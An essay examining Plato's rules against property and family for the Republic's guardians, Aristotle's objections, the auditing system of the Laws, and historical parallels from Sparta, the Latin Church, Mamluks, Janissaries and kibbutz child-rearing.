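Plato has a much better answer for the rulers. Socrates says that a city will be well governed only if its rulers know of a better life than ruling, because people who are hungry for private goods will fight over office (521a–b). That better life is philosophy. Scott explains that the rulers spend most of their time contemplating the forms, which are unchanging realities such as justice and goodness. They think this is the greatest happiness, so they regard governing as a chore, are glad to give it up, and have little reason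 to seize land.

Scholars disagree about whether having to govern makes a philosopher less happy. Scott lists Brown and Morrison among those who think it does, and Irwin, Kraut and Smith among those who don't. If it does, he may be tempted to neglect his duties, though not to get rich from them, and neglect is less of a threat to the producers than greed.

But the full benefit of philosophy comes late and to very few. A future ruler spends ten years on mathematics, five on philosophical argument and fifteen in military and administrative posts, and comes to know the form of the good only at fifty. The auxiliaries never gain this knowledge, although they hold the weapons. For them, Socrates has to rely on the pleasures of an Olympic winner, which are largely those of honour.

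### Paying soldiers in honour

Plato gives the guardians many honours. After a battle, the soldiers crown the man who fought best and shake his hand. At festivals, the city honours brave men and women with hymns, special seats, meat and full cups of wine. Plato cites Homer's *Iliad*, where Ajax receives the long back cut of the ox for his courage. Soldiers who die gloriously count as members of the golden race. Anyone who deserts his post or throws away his weapons becomes a farmer or a craftsman, and the city lets the enemy keep any of its soldiers they capture.

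Honour has some advantages over money as a reward. A soldier can't store it privately, and he can't leave it to a son because he doesn't know which children are his. He earns it by serving the city and can lose it by behaving disgracefully, so the desire for it often leads him to act as Plato wants.

Honour is scarcer than food. The city can feed all 1,000 guardians equally well, but it can't give each of them the prize for bravery, because the prize is worth having only if most people don't get it. When the soldiers crown one man, he is delighted and his closest rival may be bitter. Socrates abolished private households to prevent this kind of divided feeling.

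A man who loves honour may also begin to care more about the prize than about the city. He may urge an unnecessary campaign to distinguish himself, or let a rival's plan fail. In Book VIII, Plato makes such men the rulers of the first regime to replace the ideal city.

In Plato's defence, honour depends on other people, who can refuse to give it. If the guardians admire restraint, an ambitious soldier will have to show restraint to win honour. The system therefore works only if the guardians who award honours judge well, and their judgement comes from their education.

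### Why nobody becomes a tyrant to keep warm

Aristotle returns to such motives when he discusses another reformer, Phaleas of Chalcedon, who wanted all citizens to own equal amounts of land. Phaleas thought a new colony could start out equal, and an established city could become equal if the rich gave dowries without receiving any and the poor received them without giving any. Aristotle agrees that equal estates would prevent some quarrels, but he says a lawgiver needs to equalise people's desires rather than their possessions. He says ordinary people revolt because property is unequal, while the upper class revolts because honours are equal. He quotes Achilles' complaint in Homer that good and bad men receive the same honour.

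Aristotle then matches three motives for crime with three remedies:

- **Need:** A man who is cold or hungry may become a robber. He needs a moderate amount of property and some work to do.
- **Craving:** A man may want things beyond the necessities of life and commit crimes to satisfy the desire. He needs self-control.
- **Pleasure without pain:** A man may want enjoyments that no painful craving precedes. If he wants pleasures that depend only on himself, he will find them in philosophy, because every other kind depends on other people.

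Equal estates address only crimes that come from need, and Aristotle thinks the greatest crimes come from excess. "Men do not become tyrants in order that they may not suffer cold," he says, which is why cities greatly honour a man who kills a tyrant but not one who kills a thief. He observes that people used to be satisfied with a payment of two obols, a small sum, but wanted more once they got used to it.

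Plato's property rule is much stricter than Phaleas's plan, because the owner of an equal estate can still try to enlarge it. But neither a year's supply of food nor the lack of a farm will stop a man who wants to be a tyrant. Aristotle's remedies are close to Plato's own, since the guardians have a sufficient stipend and a job, they train in self-control from childhood, and the rulers also study philosophy. Aristotle's argument therefore refutes Phaleas but not Plato. But it implies that Plato must rely on education to prevent the worst crimes, and Socrates refused to assume that the guardians' education had worked.

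The property rule still makes it somewhat harder for a guardian to become a tyrant. Greek tyrants often hired bodyguards, and a guardian with no money can't hire anyone. He can, however, promise his followers high office and the producers' land once they have won. Socrates' envoys use the same method when they offer an ally the spoils of a future war.

### Soldiers who will never rule

Aristotle says it is dangerous that Socrates "makes the same persons always rule". This often causes trouble even among undistinguished people, he argues, and it will cause more among high-spirited warriors. Plato has to keep the same rulers, because in his story the god puts gold into certain souls at birth and never moves it to others.

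The objection is strong because Plato wants spirited soldiers. He needs them to be fierce in battle and trains them to care about honour. A proud, experienced officer may resent taking orders all his life even if he has no interest in land or money.

Aristotle doesn't think permanent rule is wrong in itself. In the second chapter he says it would be better for the same people always to rule, just as it is better for the same people always to make shoes. But where citizens are naturally equal, he thinks they should take turns, because it would be unjust to leave anyone out. If Plato is right that only the rulers have the knowledge governing requires, then the rulers and auxiliaries are not equal, and Aristotle's own principle supports letting the same people rule permanently.

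But the auxiliaries also have to believe it. Socrates hopes the story of the metals will persuade them, but Glaucon says the first generation won't believe it, although their descendants may. Even a soldier who believes the story may disagree with the examiners about which metal he has.

In Plato's city, the rulers come from the same body as the auxiliaries and take turns in office, so a promising soldier of 25 may expect to govern one day. The difficulty comes when he learns that he won't. Suppose that 30 guardians of about the same age hope to rule and the city chooses two. The other 28 are trained soldiers with friends in the army. A disappointed politician in Athens could go home and look after his estate or his children, but these men have neither. Plato's rules may make office matter more to those who fail to get it, because they remove the other things a man might live for.

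Socrates wants rulers who are reluctant to govern, which makes the problem slightly worse. The examiners should pass over anyone eager for power, so the men they reject are likely to include those who will most mind being rejected.

### Garrison and farmers

Guardians may also want things as a group. Aristotle argues that if the producers keep their own families and property, the city will contain two cities hostile to each other (1264a24–29). He says the guardians will be like an occupying garrison, and the farmers and craftsmen will be the real citizens. Socrates gives this argument some support, since he wants the guardians to have a camp from which they can put down revolts.

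Müller reads the whole of *Politics* II as an inquiry into what holds a city together, and notes that Aristotle says little about whether the constitutions he discusses are just. Accordingly, Aristotle's complaint here is that the city will split, not that the producers suffer an injustice. He makes a related criticism of Hippodamus of Miletus, a town planner who divided his ideal city into craftsmen, farmers and soldiers. All three classes elect the magistrates, whereas Plato's producers are unarmed and have no vote. Aristotle objects that Hippodamus's unarmed classes would become almost the slaves of the soldiers, and could hardly be loyal without a share in the government.

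Plato had already thought about divided cities, and Shorey accuses Aristotle of plagiarising the wording of his objection from him. At 422e–423b, Socrates says that other cities don't deserve the name because each is really many cities, including at least one of the rich and one of the poor, at war with each other. He says his own city will be one, and therefore truly great even with only 1,000 soldiers.

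This is a good reply as far as money is concerned. Greek civil wars often set rich rulers against poor subjects, and in Plato's city the rulers have less than many of the people they rule. A farmer has no reason to envy the guardians' meals, but he may object to paying for them or to obeying rulers he can't vote out. Plato has largely removed the division between rich and poor, but his city is still divided into armed and unarmed people.

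Socrates' second answer is that the guardians will call the producers their paymasters, and the producers will call the guardians their saviours (463a–b). If both classes mean what they say, the guardians are not much like a garrison, which usually serves somebody other than the people it controls. The names describe a fair exchange of food for protection, but only the guardians can demand more food for the same protection.

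Socrates' last answer is that unity among the guardians will keep the other citizens peaceful too (465b). In his notes to Plato, Shorey calls this one of Plato's most profound political sayings. It is plausible, since unarmed people have a poor chance against a united army and a much better one if some of the soldiers change sides. But the producers would then stay peaceful whether they were content or frightened. If the guardians agreed to raise their own stipend, their unity would ensure that no soldier sided with the producers.

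Popper thought the real purpose of the scheme was to keep the ruling class united. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he looked for the roots of totalitarianism in ancient Greece and regarded Plato as the greatest spokesman for reactionaries who had tried to reverse the changes in democratic Athens and restore a rigid class hierarchy. Bailly's *Popper on Justice in Plato* lists the principles Popper found in Plato's best city. One of them identifies the city's fate with that of its ruling class, and makes the breeding, education and shared interests of that class serve its unity. *Popper Chapter 4* explains that, on this view, Plato denies the upper class private economic interests and families because these might set its members against one another.

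Socrates defends both rules partly by arguing that they keep the guardians united. But he introduces the property rule because he fears that the guardians will turn on the other citizens, like dogs attacking the sheep they guard, and a purely selfish ruling class would be unlikely to ban itself from owning property. Popper could answer that some people prefer power to comfort and will live plainly to keep it. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why Socrates puts so much effort into protecting the other citizens from the guardians.

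Popper is therefore wrong about Plato's purpose but largely right about the effect of the two rules. They remove many of the things one guardian might want at another's expense, but not what all the guardians might want at the producers' expense, such as better rations, more wars in which to win honour, or harsher punishments for farmers who complain. A guardian could want any of these without owning a house or knowing which son is his. Socrates warns against the guardian who takes everything for himself, but he gives no similar warning about guardians who take it together.

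The promotion of gifted children may give the producers a little protection. A guardian who grew up in a potter's family might favour that family, but he would probably also object if his colleagues proposed to double what potters pay. Apart from this, a farmer with a grievance against the guardians can only take it to the guardians, because the *Republic* has no equivalent of the auditors who examine officials in Plato's *Laws*.

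## What Plato proposed in the Laws: households kept, wealth capped, officials audited

Late in life, Plato returned to the danger of corrupt rulers in the *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1926), this time letting them keep their land, wives and children. The book is a conversation between three old men walking to a temple of Zeus on Crete. Clinias, a Cretan, has to help found a colony called Magnesia, and an unnamed Athenian proposes laws for it while Megillus, a Spartan, mostly listens. An ancient biographer reports that the work was unfinished when Plato died, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on utopia* (2002).

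Magnesia has no separate class of guardians. The same citizens own the farms, serve in the army and elect the officials, so an official who tried to rob them would be robbing the city's soldiers. This removes much of the danger Socrates described when he compared guardians and citizens to dogs and sheep, though it doesn't protect the slaves and foreigners who work for the citizens.

### The best city and the second best

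At 739a–e the Athenian ranks constitutions and puts first that of a city where friends have everything in common, including wives, children and goods. Its people root out whatever is private, until even their eyes, ears and hands seem to see, hear and act in common, and they rejoice and grieve at the same things. He leaves open whether such a city exists or ever will, and suggests that its inhabitants would be "gods or sons of gods". He says human founders should take it as their model and come as close to it as they can. The Magnesians' city will be second best. They will not even farm in common, because he thinks this is beyond people with their birth and upbringing.

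The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the traditional view that the Athenian's best city is the one in the *Republic*, because he wants sharing throughout the city, whereas Socrates imposed it only on the guardians. On this reading, calling Magnesia second best doesn't imply that Plato still regarded the *Republic*'s city as the ideal.

The encyclopedia's reading is more faithful to the text than the traditional view. The traditional view has some support, since the Athenian repeats the *Republic*'s proverb about friends and its language of shared joy and grief, but he applies both to every citizen, not just to a ruling class. If everybody gives up private property, the rule no longer singles out the people with weapons, so Plato's only remaining reason for sharing is the argument from unity.

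### Farms that nobody can sell

The Athenian divides the land into 5,040 lots, one for each household. He likes the number because 59 smaller numbers divide it exactly, including every number from 1 to 10, which makes it easy to organise taxes and regiments. The citizens form twelve tribes, so each tribe has 420 households. Every lot has one piece near the city and another further out, and lots with poor soil are larger.

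No one may buy or sell an allotment of land. Officials record the allotments on cypress tablets kept in the temples, and give the magistrate with the sharpest eyes the job of catching offenders. A man therefore can't enlarge his estate by buying out his neighbours, or sell the farm that feeds his family to pay a debt.

The holder is supposed to regard his lot as the common property of the whole city. This is close to Aristotle's private ownership with common use, but Aristotle thought owning something meant being free to sell it or give it away. The Athenian moves further from Aristotle when he says that each house belongs more to the city than to its occupier or his relatives (877d).

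Each father leaves the lot to one son of his choice. He marries off his daughters without dowries and tries to place his other sons with citizens who have no sons. These rules limit what a father can do for his children but don't stop him from wanting to do more, so the Athenian also tries to change that wish by persuasion. In the long preamble to the laws, he tells fathers to leave their children plenty of modesty rather than plenty of money, since a young man does best with enough to live on and too little to attract flatterers (729a–b).

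A father can also try to get his son into office, which the family rule was meant to prevent. Magnesia relies on publicity instead. When citizens nominate the Law-wardens, the 37 senior officials who oversee the laws, each man writes his candidate's name, the candidate's father's name and his own name on a tablet. Anyone who objects to a nomination can take the tablet and display it in the marketplace for at least thirty days. A man can nominate his son, but everyone can see that he has.

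### Money and the ceiling on wealth

Private citizens may not own gold or silver. They use a local coinage, worthless abroad, for wages and everyday purchases. The city keeps a stock of ordinary Greek money for embassies and military expeditions. A traveller who comes home with some left over must exchange it. If he hides it, he forfeits it and pays a fine of at least the same amount. Anyone who knew and did not report him is also liable. These rules make it harder to take a foreign bribe or secretly hoard money that would be useful in exile. The law also discourages lending at interest by allowing the borrower to refuse to repay even the principal.

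The Athenian then sets limits on poverty and wealth, because he thinks both lead to faction (744d–745a). The lower limit is the value of the lot, which no official may allow to shrink. A citizen may own up to four times as much. Aristotle gives the limit as five times in two places, perhaps because he added goods worth four times the lot's value to the lot itself.

The upper limit on wealth has a moral argument behind it. The Athenian claims that nobody can be both extremely good and extremely rich (742e–743c), and Bury illustrates his reasoning with figures. A good man earns 300 honestly, spends 100 on necessities and 100 on worthy causes, and saves 100. A worse man earns 600, partly by dishonest means, spends 100 on necessities and nothing on worthy causes, and saves 500. This explains why unscrupulous people may get rich faster, but it doesn't rule out a good man becoming very rich through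 a gift or inheritance. The limit works whether or not the argument holds, because a man who has reached it gains nothing from further fraud unless he can hide the proceeds.

Suppose a lot is worth 50 minas (a mina was 100 drachmas), which makes the ceiling 200. A farmer owns his lot and 140 minas' worth of animals, tools and slaves. A friend then gives him cattle worth 30, which takes him to 220. He has two choices:

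- If he hands over the surplus of 20 to the city and its gods, he keeps 200 and his neighbours think well of him.
- If he keeps it, anyone may report him and collect half. On the likeliest reading of the law, the informer and the gods get 10 each, and the farmer pays another 20 out of his own property. He ends up with 180.

A farmer who cared only about money would gain 20 minas by hiding the cattle and lose 20 if he was caught, so the fine would deter him only if he thought conviction was more likely than not. But cattle are hard to hide from neighbours who can earn 10 minas for reporting them. The Law-wardens also keep a register of everyone's property, apart from a small exempt amount, and confiscate whatever a citizen has left off it. Anyone may prosecute him for profiteering. If convicted, he gets no share of any future public distribution, and his name stays on a list of criminals for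 life (754d–755a).

Paying informers gives citizens a financial interest in one another's disgrace. Aristotle raised a similar concern about Hippodamus's plan to honour useful discoveries, objecting that it might encourage informers.

Wealth below the ceiling still brings some political advantage. The Athenian divides the citizens into four property classes and takes their wealth into account in assigning offices (744b–c). Earlier he said that office should go to those most obedient to the laws, and that wealth was no reason to give it to anyone (715b–c). The two statements are hard to reconcile. The *Republic* avoided this problem because its rulers had no wealth.

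### Auditing the officials and the auditors

An official in Magnesia could use his position to improve his farm or help his relatives, so the city examines what he did in office. Many Greek cities audited their officials, but Plato makes the auditors the most honoured men in the city. He discusses them most fully at 945b–948b, where he compares a constitution to a ship held together by ropes and braces. He says that if the audit fails, the offices pull apart and the one city becomes many.

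Every year after the summer solstice, the whole city meets at the precinct of Apollo and the sun god Helios to elect three auditors. Each citizen nominates the man, other than himself, he thinks best in every way. Nominees must be at least fifty. The citizens keep the half with the most votes and vote again until three are left. The system starts with twelve auditors, three more join each year, and all serve until they are 75. If the newcomers served ten years on average, there would eventually be about thirty auditors.

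The auditors live in the precinct while they serve. They divide the public offices into twelve groups, investigate the officials, and post their verdicts in the marketplace with the penalty each man should suffer. They judge whether each official acted crookedly as well as whether his accounts were correct, so they might catch one who keeps honest books but runs the city for his own benefit. Thakkar complained that Aristotle's accounting rules would not catch such an official.

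An official who thinks the verdict unjust can appeal to a court of select judges. If he wins, he may prosecute the auditors. If he loses, his penalty doubles, unless it is death. The doubling deters guilty officials from appealing, but it may also deter an innocent one who doubts that the court will believe him.

The auditors get front seats at festivals, laurel crowns and a grand funeral, followed by yearly games in their honour. Anyone may indict an auditor who turns bad after his election. The Law-wardens, the select judges and the other auditors, including retired ones, hear the case. A convicted auditor loses his office, his honours and his place in the auditors' tomb. A prosecutor who wins less than a fifth of the votes pays a fine of two to twelve minas, depending on his property class.

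Plato answers the question of who guards the guardians by having officials check each other, rather than by adding an endless series of higher officials. The auditors presumably examine the Law-wardens, since they examine every office, and the Law-wardens help to try the auditors. This could fail if the two groups agreed to protect each other, but an ordinary farmer could still bring a charge, and they would then have to hold a formal trial to acquit a colleague.

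### Why knowledge of the good is not enough

The Athenian gives one reason for these checks in his history of the early Greek kingdoms (691c–d). He says that too much power ruins a soul, as too much sail ruins a ship, and that no mortal soul, "when young and irresponsible" (answerable to nobody), can hold the highest power without falling into folly. Sparta's neighbours had relied on their kings' oaths. Sparta survived, he thinks, because it had two kings instead of one, gave 28 elders an equal say in the most important matters, and later added the ephors, a board of annual magistrates.

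The word "young" does not rule out the rulers of the *Republic*, who govern only from the age of fifty. At 875a–d Plato drops this qualification. The Athenian says it is hard to see that the art of politics must put the public interest first and that doing so benefits individuals too. But even a man who fully understood this would not live by it if he had absolute power and answered to no one. His mortal nature would always drive him towards *pleonexia* and his own affairs, as it avoids pain and pursues pleasure.

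This passage seriously challenges the *Republic*, where Socrates relied on tests to find rulers with an unshakeable belief in the common good. The Athenian predicts that unaccountable power will defeat that belief even in a man who knows it is true. He blames the desire to avoid pain and chase pleasure rather than land or money. A ruler with no property still has that desire, so the ban on property would only reduce his opportunities to act on it.

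Plato would exempt from law a man who, by some divine chance, was able to rule well without supervision, because he thinks it isn't right for reason to be subject to anything. But he says such a nature exists nowhere, "except in small degree", so cities must rely on law. Law is second best because it deals with what is generally true and can't foresee every case.

### The myth of Kronos

Plato's Athenian makes the same point with a story at 713c–714a. In a distant age, the god Kronos knew that no human being could control all human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he appointed daemons, beings of a nobler and more divine race, to rule the cities. People likewise rule their oxen and goats themselves rather than putting one of the animals in charge. Under the daemons, humans had peace and justice and no civil wars.

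The comparison with herdsmen does not fully support the Athenian's argument. In Book I of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus points out that shepherds fatten their sheep for their own profit or their master's. A ruler of a different species has no relatives among his subjects to promote, but he may still want something from them. In the myth, the humans are safe because Kronos loves them and has chosen good daemons to rule them, and the difference in species alone would not have protected them.

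The daemons no longer rule, so the Athenian tells people to obey reason, the immortal element in themselves, and to call what it orders "law". The Greek words for "reason" and "law", *nous* and *nomos*, sound alike. He calls magistrates servants of the laws and says that a city is close to ruin when its laws have no power over them (715c–d). But humans have to write and apply these laws, so the city still needs auditors.

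### A change of mind or a change of question?

Scholars disagree about whether Plato had become more pessimistic. Some think he never believed people could live as the *Republic* required, so the two dialogues are consistent and answer different questions. VoegelinView's *Plato on wealth poverty and the conditions of happiness* takes this view, contrasting a city that embodies perfect justice with one that people might found. Others think Plato once believed the *Republic*'s city was possible and later changed his mind about human nature.

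Each view has a difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone who thinks Plato was answering a different question in the *Laws* must show that the *Republic* already treats its city as unattainable, although Socrates often insists that it could exist. Anyone who thinks Plato changed his mind must explain why. The usual explanation, his disappointing visits to the rulers of Sicily, is philosophically unsatisfactory according to the encyclopedia.

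The passage at 875a–d suggests that Plato changed his mind, but only in part. He still believes that perfect knowledge would entitle someone to rule without laws, but he now doubts that anyone has the character to go with that knowledge. Someone who thinks his view stayed the same could reply that the Athenian is describing a single autocrat, whereas the *Republic*'s rulers have colleagues and no property. Those differences would make the *Republic*'s rulers safer, but they still answer to nobody outside their own class, which is the condition the Athenian warns against.

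### Aristotle on the drift back to the Republic

Aristotle thought that Plato had changed less than he intended. In *Politics* II.6, he says that Plato wanted Magnesia, the city of the *Laws*, to be closer to ordinary cities but "gradually brings round" the plan to the ideal form. Apart from shared families and property, he finds it the same as the city of the *Republic*, with the same education, common meals and citizens who do no menial work. The only other differences he lists are that Magnesia extends the meals to women and has 5,000 soldiers instead of 1,000. Aristotle also calls the speaker in the *Laws* "Socrates", although Socrates isn't in the dialogue. Jowett, in *Plato’s The Laws*, attributes this to how completely the ancients identified Socrates with Plato.

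The charge is partly fair, since the Athenian tells founders to stay as close to the best city as they can. He admits that people may refuse to accept fixed property and a ban on gold, and that he might seem to be moulding citizens out of wax (745e–746a). But Aristotle's list of similarities covers how the citizens live and omits how they control their officials. He criticises the elections at length but ignores the auditors, who are the greatest change from the *Republic* for anyone worried about corrupt rulers.

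Aristotle's best objection concerns the fixed number of farms. If the land can't be divided, he says, surplus children will get nothing, and poverty leads to revolution and crime. Suppose 1,000 households have no son and 1,500 have two. The city can place 1,000 of the younger sons in the households without one, but the other 500 will have no land. Aristotle is wrong to say that Plato left the population unregulated, because the Athenian proposes to encourage or discourage births and, as a last resort, to send the surplus to a colony. But these remedies take time, and the 500 already have a reason to want somebody else's farm.

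Despite these criticisms, Aristotle borrowed extensively from the *Laws* for his own ideal city in the last two books of the *Politics*, according to Lockwood, who cites Malcolm Schofield. Aristotle also points out that when a city chooses its magistrates from a group that is itself elected, a few men who stick together can decide every election. The audit has a similar weakness. The whole city chooses Magnesia's auditors, which makes it hard for a faction to fill the office with its own members. But a small court tries the auditors, and a faction that controlled it could protect a corrupt auditor or remove an honest one.

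## Historical elites without heirs or estates

As far as anyone knows, no real city adopted both of Plato's rules, but several societies limited property or family life for soldiers, priests or whole communities. Spartan citizens were supposed to have no gold or silver. Latin priests could have no lawful children, and the slave soldiers of Egypt and the Ottoman Empire were taken from their parents and could not pass on their rank. In the kibbutzim of Israel, all members gave up private property and raised their children in shared houses. Each society removed only part of what Plato wanted to, mostly for its own reasons, but the cases show what people did with the private interests they had left.

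### Sparta: no coin, but private estates

Spartan citizens trained for war from boyhood, ate at common messes and left the farming to helots. Ancient writers say the lawgiver Lycurgus replaced gold and silver with heavy iron money so that citizens would compete in courage rather than wealth. According to Plutarch, when the general Lysander sent home a fortune after defeating Athens in 404 BC, the Spartans kept it for public use and made private possession of such money a capital crime. Xenophon, an Athenian who knew Sparta well, later complained that men who had once been afraid to be caught with gold now boasted of it. Stephen Hodkinson, a modern historian of Spartan property, doubts there was a general ban before 404 and argues that Sparta had always had rich and poor citizens.

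The Spartans kept private land and families. Aristotle blames their inheritance laws for concentrating the land in a few hands (*Politics* II.9). The law made it shameful to buy or sell an inheritance, but a man could give or bequeath his land to anyone, and fathers gave large dowries. Women held nearly two-fifths of the land.

This hurt the army because each citizen had to contribute to his mess and lost his citizenship if he couldn't. Suppose an estate yields 120 measures of barley a year, a household eats 50 and the mess requires 20. An only son who inherits the estate has 50 to spare. If three sons divide it, each gets 40, too little to feed his household, and all three lose their citizenship. A neighbour's only son marries an heiress and ends up with 240. The city has lost three soldiers without anyone selling land. Sparta made this worse by exempting a father of three sons from military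 service and a father of four from all public burdens. Aristotle says the country could have supported 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 heavy infantry, yet it had fewer than 1,000 citizens and never recovered from a single defeat, at Leuctra in 371 BC.

The ephors, the annual magistrates who supervised even the kings, came from the whole citizen body. Aristotle says some were so poor they were easy to bribe, and that in one recent affair bribed ephors did their best to ruin the city. This supports Plato's insistence that the guardians' stipend must never fall short. But Aristotle also says that many members of the council of elders took bribes and showed favouritism. The elders came from the nobility, so they were probably not poor, but they served for life, and Aristotle complains that nobody held them properly to account.

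Aristotle concludes that Sparta's lawgiver "has made his city poor, and his citizens greedy". The treasury was empty because Spartans disliked paying taxes and, since they owned most of the land, did not look closely at what one another paid. Plato's rule that guardians keep their storerooms open to one another has the same weakness, because mutual inspection does little good when all the guardians want the same thing.

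Sparta is only a partial test of the property rule. A Spartan might have no silver, but he had an estate to enlarge, daughters to marry off and sons who would lose their rank if he left them too little. Plato would have predicted greed like his in a soldier with a household. Lockwood notes that scholars disagree about whether Aristotle describes Sparta accurately and explains its decline correctly. At most, the case shows that banning coin does little good if other wealth still decides a family's future.

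### The Latin Church: no sons, but many nephews

Popes and councils had been telling the higher clergy to abstain from sex since the fourth century, but many priests still had wives in the eleventh. Reformers mostly argued that a man who handled the sacraments should be pure, but they also worried about property. At Pavia in 1022, Pope Benedict VIII complained that clergy who were serfs of the Church were marrying free women so that their children would be free and could carry off church land. He decreed that the children should be serfs of the Church as well. In 1139, the Second Lateran Council declared the marriages of higher clergy invalid.

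The Church enforced clerical celibacy unevenly. Many priests went on living with women, and some bishops collected regular fines from them, which worked like licence fees. A priest's son could not become a priest without special permission, but popes often gave it.

Even so, the celibacy law made it much harder to inherit church office. In parts of eleventh-century Brittany, bishops had passed their sees from father to son, and the practice died out as the reform took hold. Celibacy was probably not the only reason, since the reformers were also fighting the sale of offices and the power of local lords to choose bishops.

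Popes still had families to promote. "Nepotism" comes from the Latin word for a nephew or grandson, and by the late sixteenth century a pope's nephew commonly served as a cardinal and his chief assistant. Urban VIII, pope from 1623 to 1644, made a brother and two nephews cardinals, and his family became enormously rich. The historian Wolfgang Reinhard argues that papal nepotism both provided for the pope's relatives and helped him govern. A new pope, often an old man, worked among cardinals his predecessors had chosen, and he could trust a nephew who owed him his position.

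Popes who had children usually put them first. Paul III, elected in 1534, made two teenage grandsons cardinals within months. In 1545 he gave his son the duchy of Parma and Piacenza, which the family ruled until 1731. This suggests that nephews were substitutes for sons. But kings with sons also gave offices to their nephews, so it doesn't show how much celibacy increased the favours that popes' nephews received.

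In 1692, Pope Innocent XII issued a bull that forbade popes to enrich their relatives with church offices and revenues, and allowed them to make at most one relative a cardinal. Papal nepotism declined sharply, but about a century later Pius VI still built a palace in Rome for a nephew. The bull banned the favours, as an auditor in Plato's *Laws* might have done, without trying to weaken popes' attachment to their relatives.

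Plato's family rule would have prevented favoritism toward nephews more thoroughly than clerical celibacy did. A priest knew his siblings and so knew their children, but a guardian who doesn't know his parents can't identify his nephews. Papal nepotism therefore shows what happens when a ruler has no lawful heirs but still knows his relatives. Unlike the guardians, most priests could also own private property and commanded no soldiers.

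### Mamluks: a nobility that started again each generation

*Mamluk* is Arabic for "owned". The mamluks who ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517 were mostly born outside the Islamic world, among the Turks north of the Black Sea and later the Circassians of the Caucasus. Dealers sold them as boys to a sultan or a senior officer, who converted them to Islam, trained them in barracks and freed them to serve as cavalry. Their masters wanted soldiers with no tribe or local relatives to compete for their loyalty.

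Mamluks' sons were born free and Muslim, so they had not gone through the slavery and training that made their fathers part of the elite. They usually served in a less prestigious corps, and the army bought new boys to replace the fathers. David Ayalon, the leading twentieth-century historian of the system, called it a one-generation nobility. Later historians have stressed the exceptions. The sultan Qalawun, a former slave, took the throne in 1279, and his descendants held it for most of the next century. One of them, Hasan, promoted many sons of mamluks to high command.

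Officers could still provide for their children despite the bar on hereditary rank. They received the revenue of particular estates only while they held their posts, but they could use their own wealth to found a mosque or school and name their descendants as its paid administrators. They also married and kept households, so they had far more to gain from office than Plato's guardians.

The mamluks formed strong new loyalties in place of the old ones. A freed soldier treated his former master somewhat like a father and the men who had trained with him like brothers. This is the best evidence that Plato's guardians could come to feel like relatives without knowing who their relatives were. But the feeling came from years in the same barracks, and it extended to one master's household rather than to the whole army. These artificial families could therefore produce faction as easily as natural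 ones. Baybars and the other officers who killed the sultan Qutuz in 1260 belonged to a regiment that had been at odds with Qutuz's household for years.

### Janissaries: from slaves of the sultan to a hereditary corps

The janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's standing infantry, founded in the fourteenth century. For much of their history, officials recruited them by taking boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans. The boys converted to Islam, learned Turkish and lived in barracks on the sultan's pay. In principle they could not marry during active service, and their sons could not join.

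Many of the boys were old enough to remember home. Sokollu Mehmed, a Bosnian Serb who entered the sultan's service through the same levy, became grand vizier. In 1557, when he was already a senior minister, the government restored the Serbian patriarchate under one of his relatives. Plato would have had the same difficulty with a potter's son who became a guardian and still knew his father.

The restrictions weakened during the sixteenth century. Older janissaries gained permission to marry, others married without it, and by the end of the century their sons were joining the corps. The corps grew from about 8,000 men in the 1520s to well over 30,000 by the early 1600s, and the levy of Christian boys gradually fell out of use. Many janissaries opened shops or joined craft guilds.

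Long wars had forced the sultans to recruit more infantry with guns, and inflation had reduced the value of the soldiers' pay. In 1589, the janissaries revolted because the government had paid them in debased coin. Some of them probably took up trades because they needed the money, so their history does not fit neatly with Plato's story of soldiers who acquire households and turn into wolves. Plato's guardians would not have had to worry about debased pay, since they received food instead of coin.

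The corps also defended its collective interests. Janissaries killed Osman II in 1622, after rumours that he meant to replace them, and helped depose Selim III in 1807, after he created a rival army. Mahmud II destroyed the corps with artillery in 1826. Marriage and hereditary entry gave the Janissaries more to defend, but a corps of bachelors would also have had reason to resist a sultan who planned to abolish it.

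Whether all this counts as corruption depends on whom the janissaries were supposed to serve. The sultans had separated them from their families to protect the dynasty, not the people. The historian Baki Tezcan argues that in the seventeenth century the janissaries helped to limit royal power and had ties with the townspeople of Istanbul. A soldier who kept a shop in the bazaar had a private stake, but he also shared some interests with the other shopkeepers. Socrates said that people care most for those whose interests coincide with their own. On that principle, this soldier may have been a safer guardian of the bazaar than one who lived only in the barracks.

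### The kibbutz children's houses

Young Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe founded the first kibbutz in 1910. Members pooled their income, ate in a common dining hall and owned almost nothing privately. Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*, explain that the founders also set up children's houses, where the children ate, played and slept. They wanted to free women to work, reduce fathers' authority and raise people suited to communal life. They also worried about safety, and in the early days the children slept in the only brick building while the adults lived in tents.

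The kibbutz had no ruling class, and every child knew its parents and spent part of the day with them, so we can learn little from it about whether hiding parentage makes officials fairer. It is a much better test of Aristotle's claim that a child who belongs to everyone will be neglected.

In kibbutz infants' houses of the early 1990s, two caregivers typically looked after six babies during the day, and researchers rated kibbutz day care the best in Israel. At night, however, two women watched over all the children under twelve, mostly by intercom from a central building. A new pair took over every week, so a baby might encounter about fifty different women in six months. Aristotle argued that affection becomes watery when many fathers share the same children, and few arrangements have come closer to what he described.

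Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, tested whether sleeping away from home affected infants' attachment to their mothers. They compared 23 infants who slept in communal houses with 25 who spent the day in similar houses but slept at home. The infants were 14 to 22 months old, and each came from a different infants' house. The researchers used the Strange Situation procedure. The mother twice leaves her child for about three minutes, and observers classify how the child behaves when she returns. A securely attached child may be upset but calms down with her. An insecurely attached child may avoid her, or cling to her and resist her at the same time.

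Twenty of the 25 home sleepers (80 per cent) were securely attached, compared with 11 of the 23 communal sleepers (48 per cent). All the insecure infants were of the clinging and resisting kind. When the researchers added a fourth category for disorganised behaviour, the secure share fell to 60 per cent of the home sleepers and 26 per cent of the communal sleepers.

The researchers could not assign families to sleeping arrangements at random, so they checked whether the two groups were similar in other ways. They found no significant differences in the infants' temperament, the quality of their day care or how their mothers played with them. The judges who classified the infants did not know where the infants slept. Mothers whose infants slept at home had gone away from them more often, but this did not explain the result.

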